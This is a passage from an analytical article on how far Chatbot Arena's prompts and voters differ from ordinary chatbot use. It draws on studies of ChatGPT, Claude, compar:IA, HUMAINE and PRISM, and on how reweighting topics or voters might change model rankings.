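The coding figures are easier to compare than the mathematics figures, because both definitions of coding cover writing, debugging and explaining code. Caoui's definition of mathematics includes logic puzzles, which are popular as tests on Arena, while OpenAI's mentions only mathematical problems, calculations and other work with numbers. Some of Arena's apparent excess of mathematics, particularly in 2024, may therefore be logic puzzles.

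The two studies also used different classifiers. Caoui used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and gave it everything the user had written in a conversation. OpenAI's classifier labelled one message at a time, so a conversation that starts with a question about Python and ends with a request to write an email could be counted under different topics in the two studies.

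Caoui covered only battles in English, while Chatterji and colleagues covered ChatGPT use around the world. If people who write in other languages ask Arena for coding help more often, his figures understate how technical Arena prompts are. Caoui's figures for 2025 also count a long evaluation session once per vote. OpenAI calls the ChatGPT figures shares of messages, but they appear to count each conversation only once, because the researchers drew a single message from each.

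These differences could account for a gap of two or three percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain why coding is nearly three times as common on Arena.

OpenAI has kept publishing figures on how people use ChatGPT. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages up to September 2026 and adds Go, another plan for individuals. It still leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Arena's public prompts end in July 2025, so no one can yet compare the two for more recent months.

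### Claude, agents and programming interfaces

The comparison is different for Claude. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2 percent for computer programming with a 2025 study by Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, in which 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations were about coding. They attribute the difference partly to who uses each product.

The two percentages are not directly comparable because Handa and colleagues included only conversations that might involve a task from someone's job. Coding's share of all Claude conversations was therefore probably lower than 33 percent. But it would still exceed the 13.1 percent Caoui found on Arena as long as at least 40 percent of Claude conversations were work-related, even if none of the others involved code.

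Under a broader definition of coding, Arena's share is much closer to Claude's. LMArena found that 25.8 percent of conversations in summer 2025 involved code. Claude's coding share would exceed that only if at least 78 percent of its conversations were work-related, again assuming the rest involved no code. Arena therefore probably underrepresents coding compared with Claude.

Chatbot use as a whole probably resembles ChatGPT use more than Claude use. ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025, according to an estimate that Chatterji and colleagues cite. If a third of Claude conversations were about coding and ChatGPT were given ten times Claude's weight, coding would make up about 7 percent of the combined total. That is slightly more than half of coding's share on Arena by Caoui's measure.

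Including AI agents and API use could raise the figure considerably. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent of ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and to software that uses models through an API. If they are right, the technical share of ChatGPT messages fell while people's overall use of AI for programming grew.

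This kind of use has grown quickly. On OpenRouter, one marketplace that passes API requests to many companies' models, it grew about a hundredfold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, according to estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, each typically a little shorter than a word.

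However, token counts are a poor guide to what most people want. An agent that repeatedly reads a large program can use more tokens in an afternoon than someone who asks for recipes uses in a year. A benchmark weighted by tokens would represent the heaviest users, which may be companies.

### Other public collections of prompts

WildChat contains conversations from an independent chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed to make their conversations public for research. Researchers can therefore read them, but WildChat is not necessarily a better match for Arena than ChatGPT is, because its users also chose to take part and also differ from ChatGPT's users.

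*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses OpenAI's topics to compare WildChat conversations from Australia with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Writing made up a similar share of work-related conversations in both, at 38 percent in the Australian data and 40 percent in OpenAI's. Non-work conversations differed more. Self-expression, which covers small talk, role play and personal reflection, made up 41 percent of them in the Australian data but only 11 percent in OpenAI's. Practical guidance made up just 8 percent of the Australian non-work conversations.

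The Australian conversations may not be typical of WildChat as a whole, but they show that public chat logs can depart from ordinary use in quite different directions. If they were the standard, Arena's main failing would appear to be a shortage of small talk and role play. Casual conversation, the closest category in Caoui's study, made up only about 4 percent of English battles on Arena.

WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published, and many of them still wanted to talk about themselves or role-play. Arena may get fewer such prompts mainly because it presents itself as a place to compare models, rather than because it publishes conversations.

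The French government's compar:IA shows that a site can have users compare anonymous models without attracting mostly technical prompts. Science and technology of all kinds made up about 18 percent of its topics by February 2026, while Jung and colleagues put software and AI alone at about 30 percent on Arena. Politics and government made up 6.4 percent on compar:IA, law 3.5 percent and health 3.2 percent.

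Termignon and colleagues also describe an analysis of more than 175,000 compar:IA conversations by Bunka.ai, a startup. The four main uses were learning, seeking advice, creating content and retrieving information, which are close to the leading uses of ChatGPT. Visitors use the site's suggested prompts in less than 6 percent of queries, so the suggestions can't explain much of this result. The site's heavy use in schools probably explains more of it.

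### Short exchanges and new texts

Conversations on Arena are usually short. Caoui found an average of 1.37 turns per conversation in 2024 and 1.26 in 2025, where a turn is one message from the user and the models' answers to it. LMArena tagged only about 18 percent of conversations in summer 2025 as having more than one message from the user. The study of ChatGPT gives no comparable average, but its researchers showed the classifier up to ten earlier messages, which suggests that longer exchanges are common on ChatGPT.

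People can also continue a task over several days in an ordinary chatbot. Caoui points out that many people may benefit when a model can use context from their earlier conversations, a benefit Arena's battles don't capture. Someone who wants to adjust last week's exercise plan would have to paste it into Arena and explain what went wrong. Battles also don't capture how people use models inside other products, such as Gemini in Google Search and Gmail.

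The difference may be especially large for writing. About two thirds of writing requests on ChatGPT are to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise change a text that the user provides. Fiction, including poems, is the least common of the five kinds of writing request that OpenAI distinguishes. The five together made up 28.1 percent of messages, so fiction must have made up less than 5.6 percent.

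On Arena, the creative writing tag covered 11.65 percent of prompts in summer 2025, at least twice the share of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's fiction category. Arena's tag may be broader than OpenAI's category, so the difference could be smaller. But it makes sense that people bring fewer of their own texts to Arena, since a poem about a duck is an easy way to compare two models and a letter to a landlord contains details that most people wouldn't want to publish.

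Battles differ from ordinary chats even on Arena itself. The company's account of its converted single-model chats suggests that people bring more demanding work, including more coding, when they are talking to one model. If that is also true of chatbots elsewhere, Arena's battles could contain a larger share of coding than the general public's chats, yet easier coding tasks than the ones people need help with.

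### Testing a model or getting something done

Topics say little about why someone wrote a prompt. To study this, Chatterji and colleagues divided ChatGPT messages into three types:

- "Asking" messages seek information or advice. They made up 49 percent of the total.
- "Doing" messages ask the model to produce something, such as an email or a program. They made up 40 percent, but about 56 percent of work-related messages.
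- "Expressing" messages share a thought or feeling without asking for anything. They made up 11 percent.

The last type, expressing, is hard to identify. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title that covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports a precision of 0.35 for it, meaning that only about a third of the conversations its classifier labelled as expressing belonged there.

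OpenAI's three types don't separate a test from a real request, so applying them to Arena would make its prompts look more like ordinary use than they are. Someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" almost certainly knows the answer, but the prompt looks like a request for information. A request for a working chess game looks like a task, although the person may close the page as soon as they have seen which model did better.

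Repetition is a better sign of testing, and about a fifth of Arena's prompts in 2024 repeated one that the same person had sent that day. ChatGPT's users surely test it too, especially when a new model comes out, but they have less reason to repeat a question once they have a good answer.

ChatGPT users send greetings too. Self-expression made up 4.3 percent of ChatGPT messages, including 2.4 percentage points from personal reflection, relationships, games and role play. That leaves about 2 percent for greetings and small talk, almost the same as the 2.1 percent of Arena prompts that Dunlap and colleagues identified as greetings in 2024.

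## Would the ranking change with different prompts?

Here is an invented example. Model A wins 60 percent of decisive votes against model B on coding prompts and 46 percent on everything else. If coding makes up 30 percent of the battles, A wins slightly more than half overall:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 46% = 50.2%

That gives A a lead of about 1 point on Arena's scale. If coding makes up only 5 percent of the battles, A wins 46.7 percent and trails by about 23 points.

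Recomputing an average with different weights for each topic is known as reweighting. Its effect depends on two things:

change in overall win rate = change in the topic's share × (win rate on that topic − win rate on everything else)

In the example, coding's share of prompts falls by 25 percentage points and A's two win rates differ by 14 points, so A's overall win rate falls by 3.5 points. If A had won 55 percent on both kinds of prompt, changing the mix would not have affected its overall win rate. Too many coding prompts can distort the ranking only if some models do better against their rivals on coding than on other prompts.

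Coding made up 13.1 percent of English battles on Arena in 2025 by Caoui's count, compared with 4.6 percent of ChatGPT messages. Reducing coding's share of battles to 4.6 percent would lower model A's rating by about 8 points. That could change the order of the top two models in November 2026, which were 7 points apart, but it is much less than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place. The real effect could be larger or smaller, depending on how much models' strengths differ by topic.

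### How much rankings differ by topic

Jung and colleagues ranked the models in the April to July 2025 release separately within each of their 53 mid-level categories. They ranked models by the share of decisive votes each one won, adjusted so that a model with three wins in three battles wouldn't automatically come first. They compared each category's ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

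The correlation between two rankings implies a typical change in rank. For n models, the average squared change is (1 − correlation) × (n² − 1) / 6, and the typical change is the square root of that average. The last column below assumes that each ranking includes all 53 models in the release.

| Category | Correlation with overall ranking | Typical change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Engineering, Home Maintenance, and Server & Storage | Over 0.93 | Less than 6 places |
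| Simple Queries & Quick Facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Web Frontend | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Data Processing & Analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |

The first row shows the three categories closest to the overall ranking, and the other rows show the three furthest from it. So a model that does well overall also does well in most categories, but its exact rank can be quite different.

Anthropic's Claude models gained the most in Data Processing & Analysis. None of the eight in the release ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five in this category. Jung and colleagues used a language model to suggest why voters preferred the winning answers, and its explanations consistently cited Claude's precision with structured data. That is plausible, but a language model can produce a reasonable explanation for almost any win.

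MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Allowing for chance, its win rate in mathematics was between about 76 and 88 percent, so its strength in the subject was almost certainly real.

Even a difference this large has little effect on the overall ranking, because few battles are about mathematics. The topic made up 4.1 percent of English battles on Arena in 2025, while its share on ChatGPT was 3.0 percent. If MiniMax-M1 won half of its other battles, reducing mathematics from Arena's share to ChatGPT's would lower the model's score by only about 2 points.

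The low correlation for simple queries may instead come from voters choosing almost at random, since two models' answers to a question about the capital of France, for example, will barely differ. The ranking for simple queries would then differ from the overall one even if every model were equally good at them.

The categories could also have affected the results, since Jung and colleagues had to choose how finely to divide the prompts. They repeated the process twice with each of six different cluster counts and checked which prompts fell into the categories with the most and least unusual rankings. The runs agreed on 86 percent of these prompts, so the general pattern doesn't depend much on any one set of categories.

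### How many votes are behind each ranking

Jung and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for their category ranks, but the number of votes gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. An average category has about 2,560 votes, of which about 1,850 are decisive. Each battle involves two of the 53 models, so the average model has only about 70 decisive battles in a category.

With 70 battles, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or more than 80 rating points. Neighbouring models' intervals would overlap heavily, so many changes of a few places could be due to chance. The rise of three Claude models is harder to attribute to chance, because random errors would be unlikely to raise three models from the same company.

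The evidence is much weaker for the 1,158 prompts about political and historical disputes. Kimi-K2-0711-preview, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked 16 places lower on these prompts than it did overall, the largest fall of any model. But the average model had only about 32 decisive battles on these prompts, so the margin of error was about 17 percentage points. With errors that large, at least one of the 53 models could easily fall a long way by chance. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the sample for Kimi was small.

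They also found that Kimi took one side in about 30 percent of its answers to these prompts, compared with 6 percent for all models. Voters did not clearly punish one-sided answers, so this may not explain Kimi's fall. Such answers won 54 percent of 81 decisive battles against answers that presented several viewpoints, with a confidence interval from 44 to 65 percent.

### Arena's category leaderboards

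Arena publishes separate leaderboards for many kinds of prompt, based on far more votes than the 2025 release contains. These were the leaders on 22 November 2026, according to Arena:

| Leaderboard | Votes | First place | Lead over second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text prompts | 9,241,799 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 7 points |
| Software and IT services | 3,086,586 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 point |
| Creative writing | 1,508,322 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 points |

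Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth overall, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, but on Arena's creative writing leaderboard it was at least 4 points ahead of Carbon, a swing of at least 29 points. The same model led both the overall and software leaderboards, but its lead on software was only 1 point.

Gemini 4 Carbon's scores of 1,549 in software and 1,527 overall do not show that it is better at software than at other things, because a score only has meaning relative to other models' scores in the same ranking.

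Even if a different model ranks first in one category, the overall order may change little. If Carbon was second in creative writing, Fable would be expected to win about 50.6 percent of the decisive votes between the two in that category, compared with 46.4 percent overall. Creative writing had 16 percent of the votes, so Fable's win rate on everything else would be roughly 45.6 percent. At those rates, Fable would draw level with Carbon only if creative writing made up almost nine tenths of all battles.

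Models near the top of a category can also have few votes. On 3 March 2026, Arena's creative writing leaderboard had 778,043 votes, but the model in first place had only 1,144, with a score of 1,487 plus or minus 18. The model in ninth place had 694, with a score of 1,456 plus or minus 23, and its rank could have been anywhere from first to 29th. If the intervals in November were similar, Fable's 4-point lead does not establish that it was the best model for creative writing. The 29-point swing is better evidence that it was relatively stronger there than overall.

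A model's results can depend heavily on the type of prompt. In an early example from May 2024, LMSYS found that Meta's Llama 3 70B did best against five leading rivals on brainstorming and writing, and worst on closed questions such as mathematics and translation. It won about 60 percent of decisive votes on open-ended creative requests.

LMSYS also took 1,000 battles between Llama 3 and the top three models and counted how many of its seven criteria for hard prompts each prompt met. Llama 3's win rate fell from the high fifties on the easiest prompts to the low forties on the hardest. On Arena's scale, that is roughly a change from leading by 50 points to trailing by 50. Llama 3 was near the top of the English leaderboard partly because people often asked for things it did well, and a ranking based only on hard prompts would have placed it lower.

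Some categories in that analysis were very small. Llama 3 had its highest win rate on data processing, but that category had only 19 battles, and LMSYS called the result inconclusive.

### What voters want from different prompts

Rankings by topic show that a model's relative strength can vary, but they don't explain which qualities matter for which requests. Caoui addresses this with a demand model, the kind of statistical model that economists use to work out which features of a car or a breakfast cereal make people choose it. He assumes that a voter attaches a value to each answer:

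value of an answer = value of its style + value of the model's abilities + the model's unmeasured quality + chance

Style includes length, tables, tone and readability. Abilities include benchmark scores and how much text the model can take in at once. The voter picks the more valuable answer, or "both are bad" if neither meets a minimum standard.

How much each feature matters can depend on the prompt. Someone who asks for a "concise Python script" presumably doesn't want a long answer, while someone planning a trip may want one with headings and lists. To capture this, Caoui compresses each prompt's embedding from 3,072 numbers to the three that best predict which features win votes. Prompts with similar numbers get similar weights for length, tone, coding ability and so on.

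The weights can also differ between people, since one person may like tables more than another on the same prompt. Caoui estimated the weights from 85,257 English battles from 2024 and 2025, and held back another tenth of the sample for testing.

For every kind of prompt, voters preferred models with better scores on knowledge benchmarks. On average, a model that scored 10 points higher out of 100 on these benchmarks would be expected to win about 59 percent of decisive votes against an otherwise identical model. The same difference on coding benchmarks would raise the win rate to only about 51 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect.

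This small average combines effects in opposite directions. Higher coding scores made a model more appealing on coding and mathematics prompts, but less appealing on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. If that is right, Arena's many technical prompts help models that are good at coding, and a mix closer to ordinary ChatGPT use would favour models with other strengths.

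Caoui suggests that training a model to code better may make its writing less fluent or less suited to what people want. That could be true, but he compares different models, so his data can't show that coding training makes any one model worse at writing. Companies that concentrate on coding may put less effort into conversation. His paper is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and newer models may not have the same trade-off.

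The effect of style also depended on the request. Tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, and could hurt a model on writing tasks. Complex language helped in coding and mathematics but hurt in most requests for guidance.

Caoui found that the value of a model's abilities varied more between prompts than between people, while style preferences varied more between people. Changing the mix of prompts should therefore correct more for differences in the value of abilities than for differences in taste.

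### What the ChatGPT mix changes in Caoui's results

Caoui doesn't report how the models would rank if people asked the same things on Arena as they ask ChatGPT. He uses each topic's share of ChatGPT use only to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. He finds that this surplus rose by 38 percent between July 2024 and July 2025 if people choose the best model for each prompt, and by 54 percent if they always use one company's models.

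The mix of topics hardly affects the first of these figures. Recalculating it from his results for each topic gives an increase of 38.6 percent with Arena's 2025 English mix and 38.1 percent with ChatGPT's. The two are close because the benefits grew by similar amounts in every topic, from about 35 percent in coding and writing to 45 percent in mathematics.

The ranking could still change. Two models could swap places without changing the average benefit much, and the order of the other models would have little effect on a person who uses only the best one for each prompt. Researchers could use Caoui's estimates to rank models under ChatGPT's mix of prompts, but that ranking would need confidence intervals.

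It would also match ChatGPT only in its mix of broad topics, because Caoui draws the prompts within each topic from Arena. If ChatGPT users often ask for edits to their own letters while Arena users ask for poems, giving writing more weight would mostly add weight to the poems.

### Other ways to change the mix

Category leaderboards are the simplest remedy, since someone who wants help with fiction can look at only the creative writing leaderboard. But each category has fewer votes than the overall leaderboard, and few people's needs fit one category. A small business might want a model for emails, tax questions and a little coding, and the separate leaderboards don't show how to combine the three rankings.

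The categories may also not match their names. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the "hard prompts" category mainly contains prompts that look hard, rather than prompts that language models currently struggle with. It argues that telling the two apart would take a more capable AI than the one that sorts the prompts.

In 2025, Evan Frick and colleagues, including Arena's founders, presented Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that goes further by producing a ranking for a single prompt. They trained a language model on Arena's prompts and votes. It takes a prompt and gives every competing model a score, and training adjusts the scores to predict the votes as well as possible. The scores work like those on the main leaderboard, except that they depend on the prompt.

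A law firm could run the method on 1,000 of its own questions and average the predicted win rates to get its own leaderboard, without waiting for lawyers to vote. But if few Arena users ask about maritime law, the predictions for those questions would be based on votes on questions that look similar, and the predictions could be poor on the topics where the firm most needs them.

Jung and colleagues object that this approach still relies on predetermined ideas about what makes a good evaluation. They built an interface that lets users choose the weights themselves. A user selects topics from the researchers' hierarchy, removes irrelevant subtopics and gives some topics double weight. The ranking updates immediately, and the user can read the prompts behind each result.

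Ten people who had experience with AI models tried the interface, each in a 45-minute session. One participant had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had selected. Another noticed that a Kimi model had won 100 percent of its battles in a category about mathematics education, but dismissed the result because it had so few votes. The study shows that people can use such a tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether the tool helped them choose better models.

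Giving a rare topic more weight also makes the ranking less precise. A rough formula from survey statistics shows how much:

effective number of votes = actual number / sum of (new share² / old share) over all topics

History & Geopolitics had about 2 percent of the votes in the 2025 release. If a history teacher gave that category half the total weight, the 135,634 votes would be about as informative as 11,000 equally weighted ones, and the confidence intervals would be about three and a half times as wide. Users could also adjust the weights until their favourite model came first, and Jung and colleagues warn that an organisation's choices may reflect its own biases.

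### The same voters judge every topic

All three remedies change which votes count, or how much they count, but the votes still come from Arena's users. A leaderboard for health questions would show which answers the users who asked about health preferred. If many of those users were programmers, giving health questions more weight would make programmers' opinions more influential without adding any from nurses or older patients.

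Reweighting prompts by topic gives the correct ranking for a wider population only if Arena's voters and that population would choose the same answers to the same prompts. If Arena's voters preferred long, detailed answers and most other people preferred short ones, a model that writes long answers could rank first on every topic, and no set of topic weights would lower its rank.

Even a ranking for a single subject, such as mathematics, can partly reflect voters' taste. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to problems with a definite solution. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74 percent of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56 percent of the time, often apparently because of how the answer was explained. MiniMax-M1 came first in the voters' mathematics ranking but fourth in accuracy.

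A student who only needs the right answer might do better with one of the three more accurate models, and no reweighting of the prompts would reveal that. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) evaluates models by individual people's preferences instead of an average over all users.

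## Would the ranking change with different voters?

Different voters would probably rank many closely matched models differently, but they might still agree with Arena's voters about which model is best. In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both on Arena and in a study that paid thousands of people in Britain and the United States to compare models. Lower down, the study's rankings differed noticeably between younger and older participants.

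The ideal test would be to show a representative sample of people the same pairs of answers that Arena's voters saw. The Berkeley graduate students who rejudged 160 battles did something like this, but there were only a few of them, and they were far from representative. In the larger studies, participants wrote their own prompts, so both the voters and the questions differed from Arena's.

### Why voters are harder to reweight than prompts

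When a poll reaches too many young people, pollsters can correct for it by weighting. They divide the respondents into groups and count each group according to its share of the population:

weighted win rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × win rate in that group)

Suppose that voters under 35 choose model A over model B in 60 percent of their decisive votes, and older voters do so in 48 percent. If people under 35 cast 80 percent of the votes, A wins 57.6 percent overall. If they make up 30 percent of the adult population, weighting the votes to match that population reduces A's share to 51.6 percent and its lead from about 53 rating points to 11.

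Calculating whether the ranking would change with a different mix of ages requires every voter's age, which neither Arena nor compar:IA, the French site, publishes. Researchers can work out a prompt's topic from its text years later, but they can't work out the voter's age from, for example, a question about Python.

Even if Arena asked voters for their age and country, weighting the votes by age and country would not correct for voters' interest in AI. For example, AI enthusiasts of every age might choose model A 60 percent of the time, and everyone else 45 percent. If 80 percent of Arena's voters in each age group were enthusiasts, A would win 57 percent of the votes in every group, so reweighting the age groups would not change the result. If only 10 percent of the public were enthusiasts, the public would choose A 46.5 percent of the time.

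Arena could also ask voters how interested they are in AI and weight their votes accordingly. But if 2 percent of voters had little interest in AI, compared with 60 percent of the public, each vote from that 2 percent would have to count about 70 times as much as a vote from anyone else. The ranking would then depend largely on a few people who had chosen to visit a website for comparing AI models despite having little interest in AI.

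### HUMAINE's paid participants

Recruiting people avoids part of this problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that compared 28 language models using 23,404 participants from the UK and the US. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies, and paid them £9 an hour.

The study aimed to recruit similar numbers of people from 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. One person could belong to several groups, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat counted towards three.

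Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. They had to continue for at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. The task typically took about 15 minutes. Another language model checked for one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort. Participants had to leave after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6 percent of them.

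Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions. Four covered how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly the conversation went, and how trustworthy and safe they seemed. The fifth was for the overall winner, the closest equivalent to an Arena vote.

Participants made 119,890 judgements, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons. They averaged about one comparison per person, so a small group of heavy users couldn't dominate the result as easily as on Arena.

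### How HUMAINE computes its ranking

HUMAINE's formula resembles Arena's, but includes the traits of the person voting:

advantage of A over B = difference in general skill + (difference in group adjustments) / √3

The group adjustments are small bonuses or penalties that a model receives with voters of a certain age, ethnicity or political affiliation. For example, a model that does better with young people than its general skill would predict gets a positive adjustment for that age group. A model with an advantage of 0.1 over another should win about 55 percent of the decisive votes between them, equivalent to a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale.

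The calculation estimates all the adjustments together, because a young Democrat's vote could reflect their age, their politics or neither. It also pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data show a consistent pattern, which reduces the influence of chance in small groups.

Petrova and colleagues then weighted the adjustments to match the British and American populations. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks which party people support, so the political weights must come from another source.

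The calculation assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. To check this, Petrova and colleagues looked at how often people with different combinations of traits chose a tie. Between 7 and 50 percent of the variation came from particular combinations, so the assumption is only roughly true.

### Which traits mattered most

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed, too close together to rank with confidence. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable.

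Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was largest for age:

| Trait | Groups | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over, in each country | 2.8 places |
| Politics | Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the US; Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and Reform UK supporters in the UK | 1.5 places |
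| Ethnicity | White, Hispanic, Asian and African American in the US; White, Black, Asian and other in the UK | 1.3 places |

A model's rank could depend a lot on voters' age. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants, ranking first with them in both countries.

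An average difference of 2.8 places means that the correlation between an age group's ranking and the overall one was at most about 0.94 on average. For ethnicity, the limit is about 0.99. When Jung and colleagues ranked models on Arena by topic, they found correlations between 0.60 and just over 0.93. This suggests that a voter's age matters less than the topic of the prompt, but the comparison is rough because the topic rankings had fewer votes per model and weren't adjusted to reduce the influence of chance.

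Chance probably explains part of the differences between groups in HUMAINE too. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. A model's win rate in one group, estimated from that group's data alone, would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Magistral's four-place fall in the US could easily be chance, since several models near the top had similar scores.

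Chance is less likely to explain the difference between age and the other two traits, because the groups were of similar size and random errors should have affected all three traits about equally. The order of politics and ethnicity is much less certain. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes the project's first release with 27 models, reports more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones.

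Age may also affect the ranking through the questions people ask. If older participants asked more about health and younger ones asked more about video games, the models could rank differently in the two groups even if everyone liked the same kinds of answers. Prolific planned to study how topics and demographic traits interact, but the published age figures don't separate the effect of age from the effect of topic.

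### How HUMAINE's results compare with Arena's

Petrova and colleagues don't say when they collected their data or compare their ranking with Arena's. But they tested a version of Magistral Medium from June 2025, so they must have collected at least some of their data in that month or later. Arena's votes from April to July 2025 are therefore a reasonable match.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strongest model in those votes. In LMArena's example from mid-2025, it led Grok 4 by 31 points, which means it would win about 54 percent of decisive votes between the two. In HUMAINE, Grok 4 was in the group behind second-placed DeepSeek V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore ahead of Grok 4 in both projects, but the rest of the order is harder to compare because the projects tested different sets of models.

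Agreement on first place is good evidence that Gemini's lead did not depend on the tastes of people who visit Arena. It is only one result, though, and young Americans in HUMAINE put Magistral first. Any disagreement between the two rankings would also be hard to attribute to the voters, because the projects differed in many other ways:

| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers from any country | Recruited people in the UK and US |
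| Payment | None | £9 an hour |
| Length of conversation | 1.26 turns on average in English battles in 2025 | At least 3 turns, with a median of 6 |
| Technical prompts | Coding was 13.1% of English battles in 2025 | Technical assistance was 2.4% of conversations |
| Possible votes | Either model, "tie" or "both are bad" | Either model or a tie, on five questions |

HUMAINE told participants in its main study to choose their own topic, something relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. But they were paid to think of one, whereas many Arena visitors already have a question. Information seeking made up 71.5 percent of HUMAINE's conversations, and the most common subject was health, at 12.9 percent.

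Payment could affect the results in either direction. It brings in people who would never compare models for fun, which makes the sample more representative. It also gives them a reason to finish quickly, although the required turns and the checks for low effort limit this.

The results also depend on what people are asked to judge. Ten percent of participants chose a tie for the overall winner, but 65 percent did so for trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3 ranked second for how well it did the task and eighth for communication style, a larger gap than the average difference between age groups.

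HUMAINE's participants were also partly self-selected, because they had signed up with Prolific and then accepted a study about AI. The project weights its results by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by education, income or interest in AI.

### The researchers' ties to Prolific

The HUMAINE paper's three authors all work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Prolific therefore benefits if AI developers conclude that volunteers' votes aren't good enough. Its web page promoting HUMAINE, *Beyond Technical Evals*, advertises "access to a diverse, representative pool of verified participants".

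This is a good reason to be careful with the paper's broad claims, such as that a single leaderboard is "insufficient", but a weaker reason to doubt its numbers. Petrova and colleagues published their data and presented the work at ICLR, a major peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

In its own account of the first release, Prolific also claims less than the paper does, saying that differences between groups were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings in this study". This fits the overall pattern fairly well, although Magistral ranked first among young Americans.

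### Early evidence from PRISM

An older study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), found much less agreement with Arena. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in November and December 2023. Most of the researchers came from universities, but they also recruited through Prolific and thanked Andrew Gordon, a Prolific consultant who later co-wrote the HUMAINE paper, for his advice.

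Kirk and colleagues asked participants for six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about a subject their community disagreed on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

To compare the results with Arena's, the researchers turned the ratings into wins and losses, counting differences of up to five points as ties. They then applied the same ranking method to each dataset, using only the 14 models that appeared in both. To stop frequently tested pairs of models from dominating, they drew 80 battles for each pair from each dataset, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results varied.

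OpenAI's GPT models ranked lower in PRISM than on Arena, while small open models such as Zephyr 7B ranked higher, both by too much to be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues suggest the differences could come from the topics, the more diverse participants or the incentives of a paid task.

The topics probably explain a good part of the result. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and those open conversations are more like ordinary Arena battles. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. That limit would hurt a model that wins on Arena with long, detailed answers, whoever is voting.

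An answer that declined to engage with the question also scored about 9 points lower than an otherwise similar one. Questions about abortion or religion are more likely to produce refusals than questions about Python, so a cautious model could rank lower in PRISM because of refusals that would rarely occur on Arena.

Some evidence suggests that who took part affected the ranking. When each region was ranked separately, Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa and a Llama model fell seven places in Asia. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal, so some of these regional shifts could be due to chance.

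People also disagreed when they saw the same text. Eight participants who typed "hello" received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their ratings ranged from 21 to 100. Some of them may have used the scale differently. One advantage of Arena's method is that voters choose between two answers, so they can't be generous or harsh markers, except by voting "both are bad".

PRISM included samples from the UK and US designed to match each country's census on age, sex and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues used them to simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 men tended to get lower ratings from the whole sample than one chosen by 100 people of both sexes. If most of Arena's voters are men, as some bloggers guess, this is a reason to expect its ranking to suit everyone else less well. The researchers warn that the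 samples are small, and that men may have chosen differently partly because they talked about different things.

Participants in the American sample picked the most popular model as their first choice only about 45 percent of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Even if the voters had been perfectly representative, more than half would have preferred another model.

### What happens when Arena's votes are split by language

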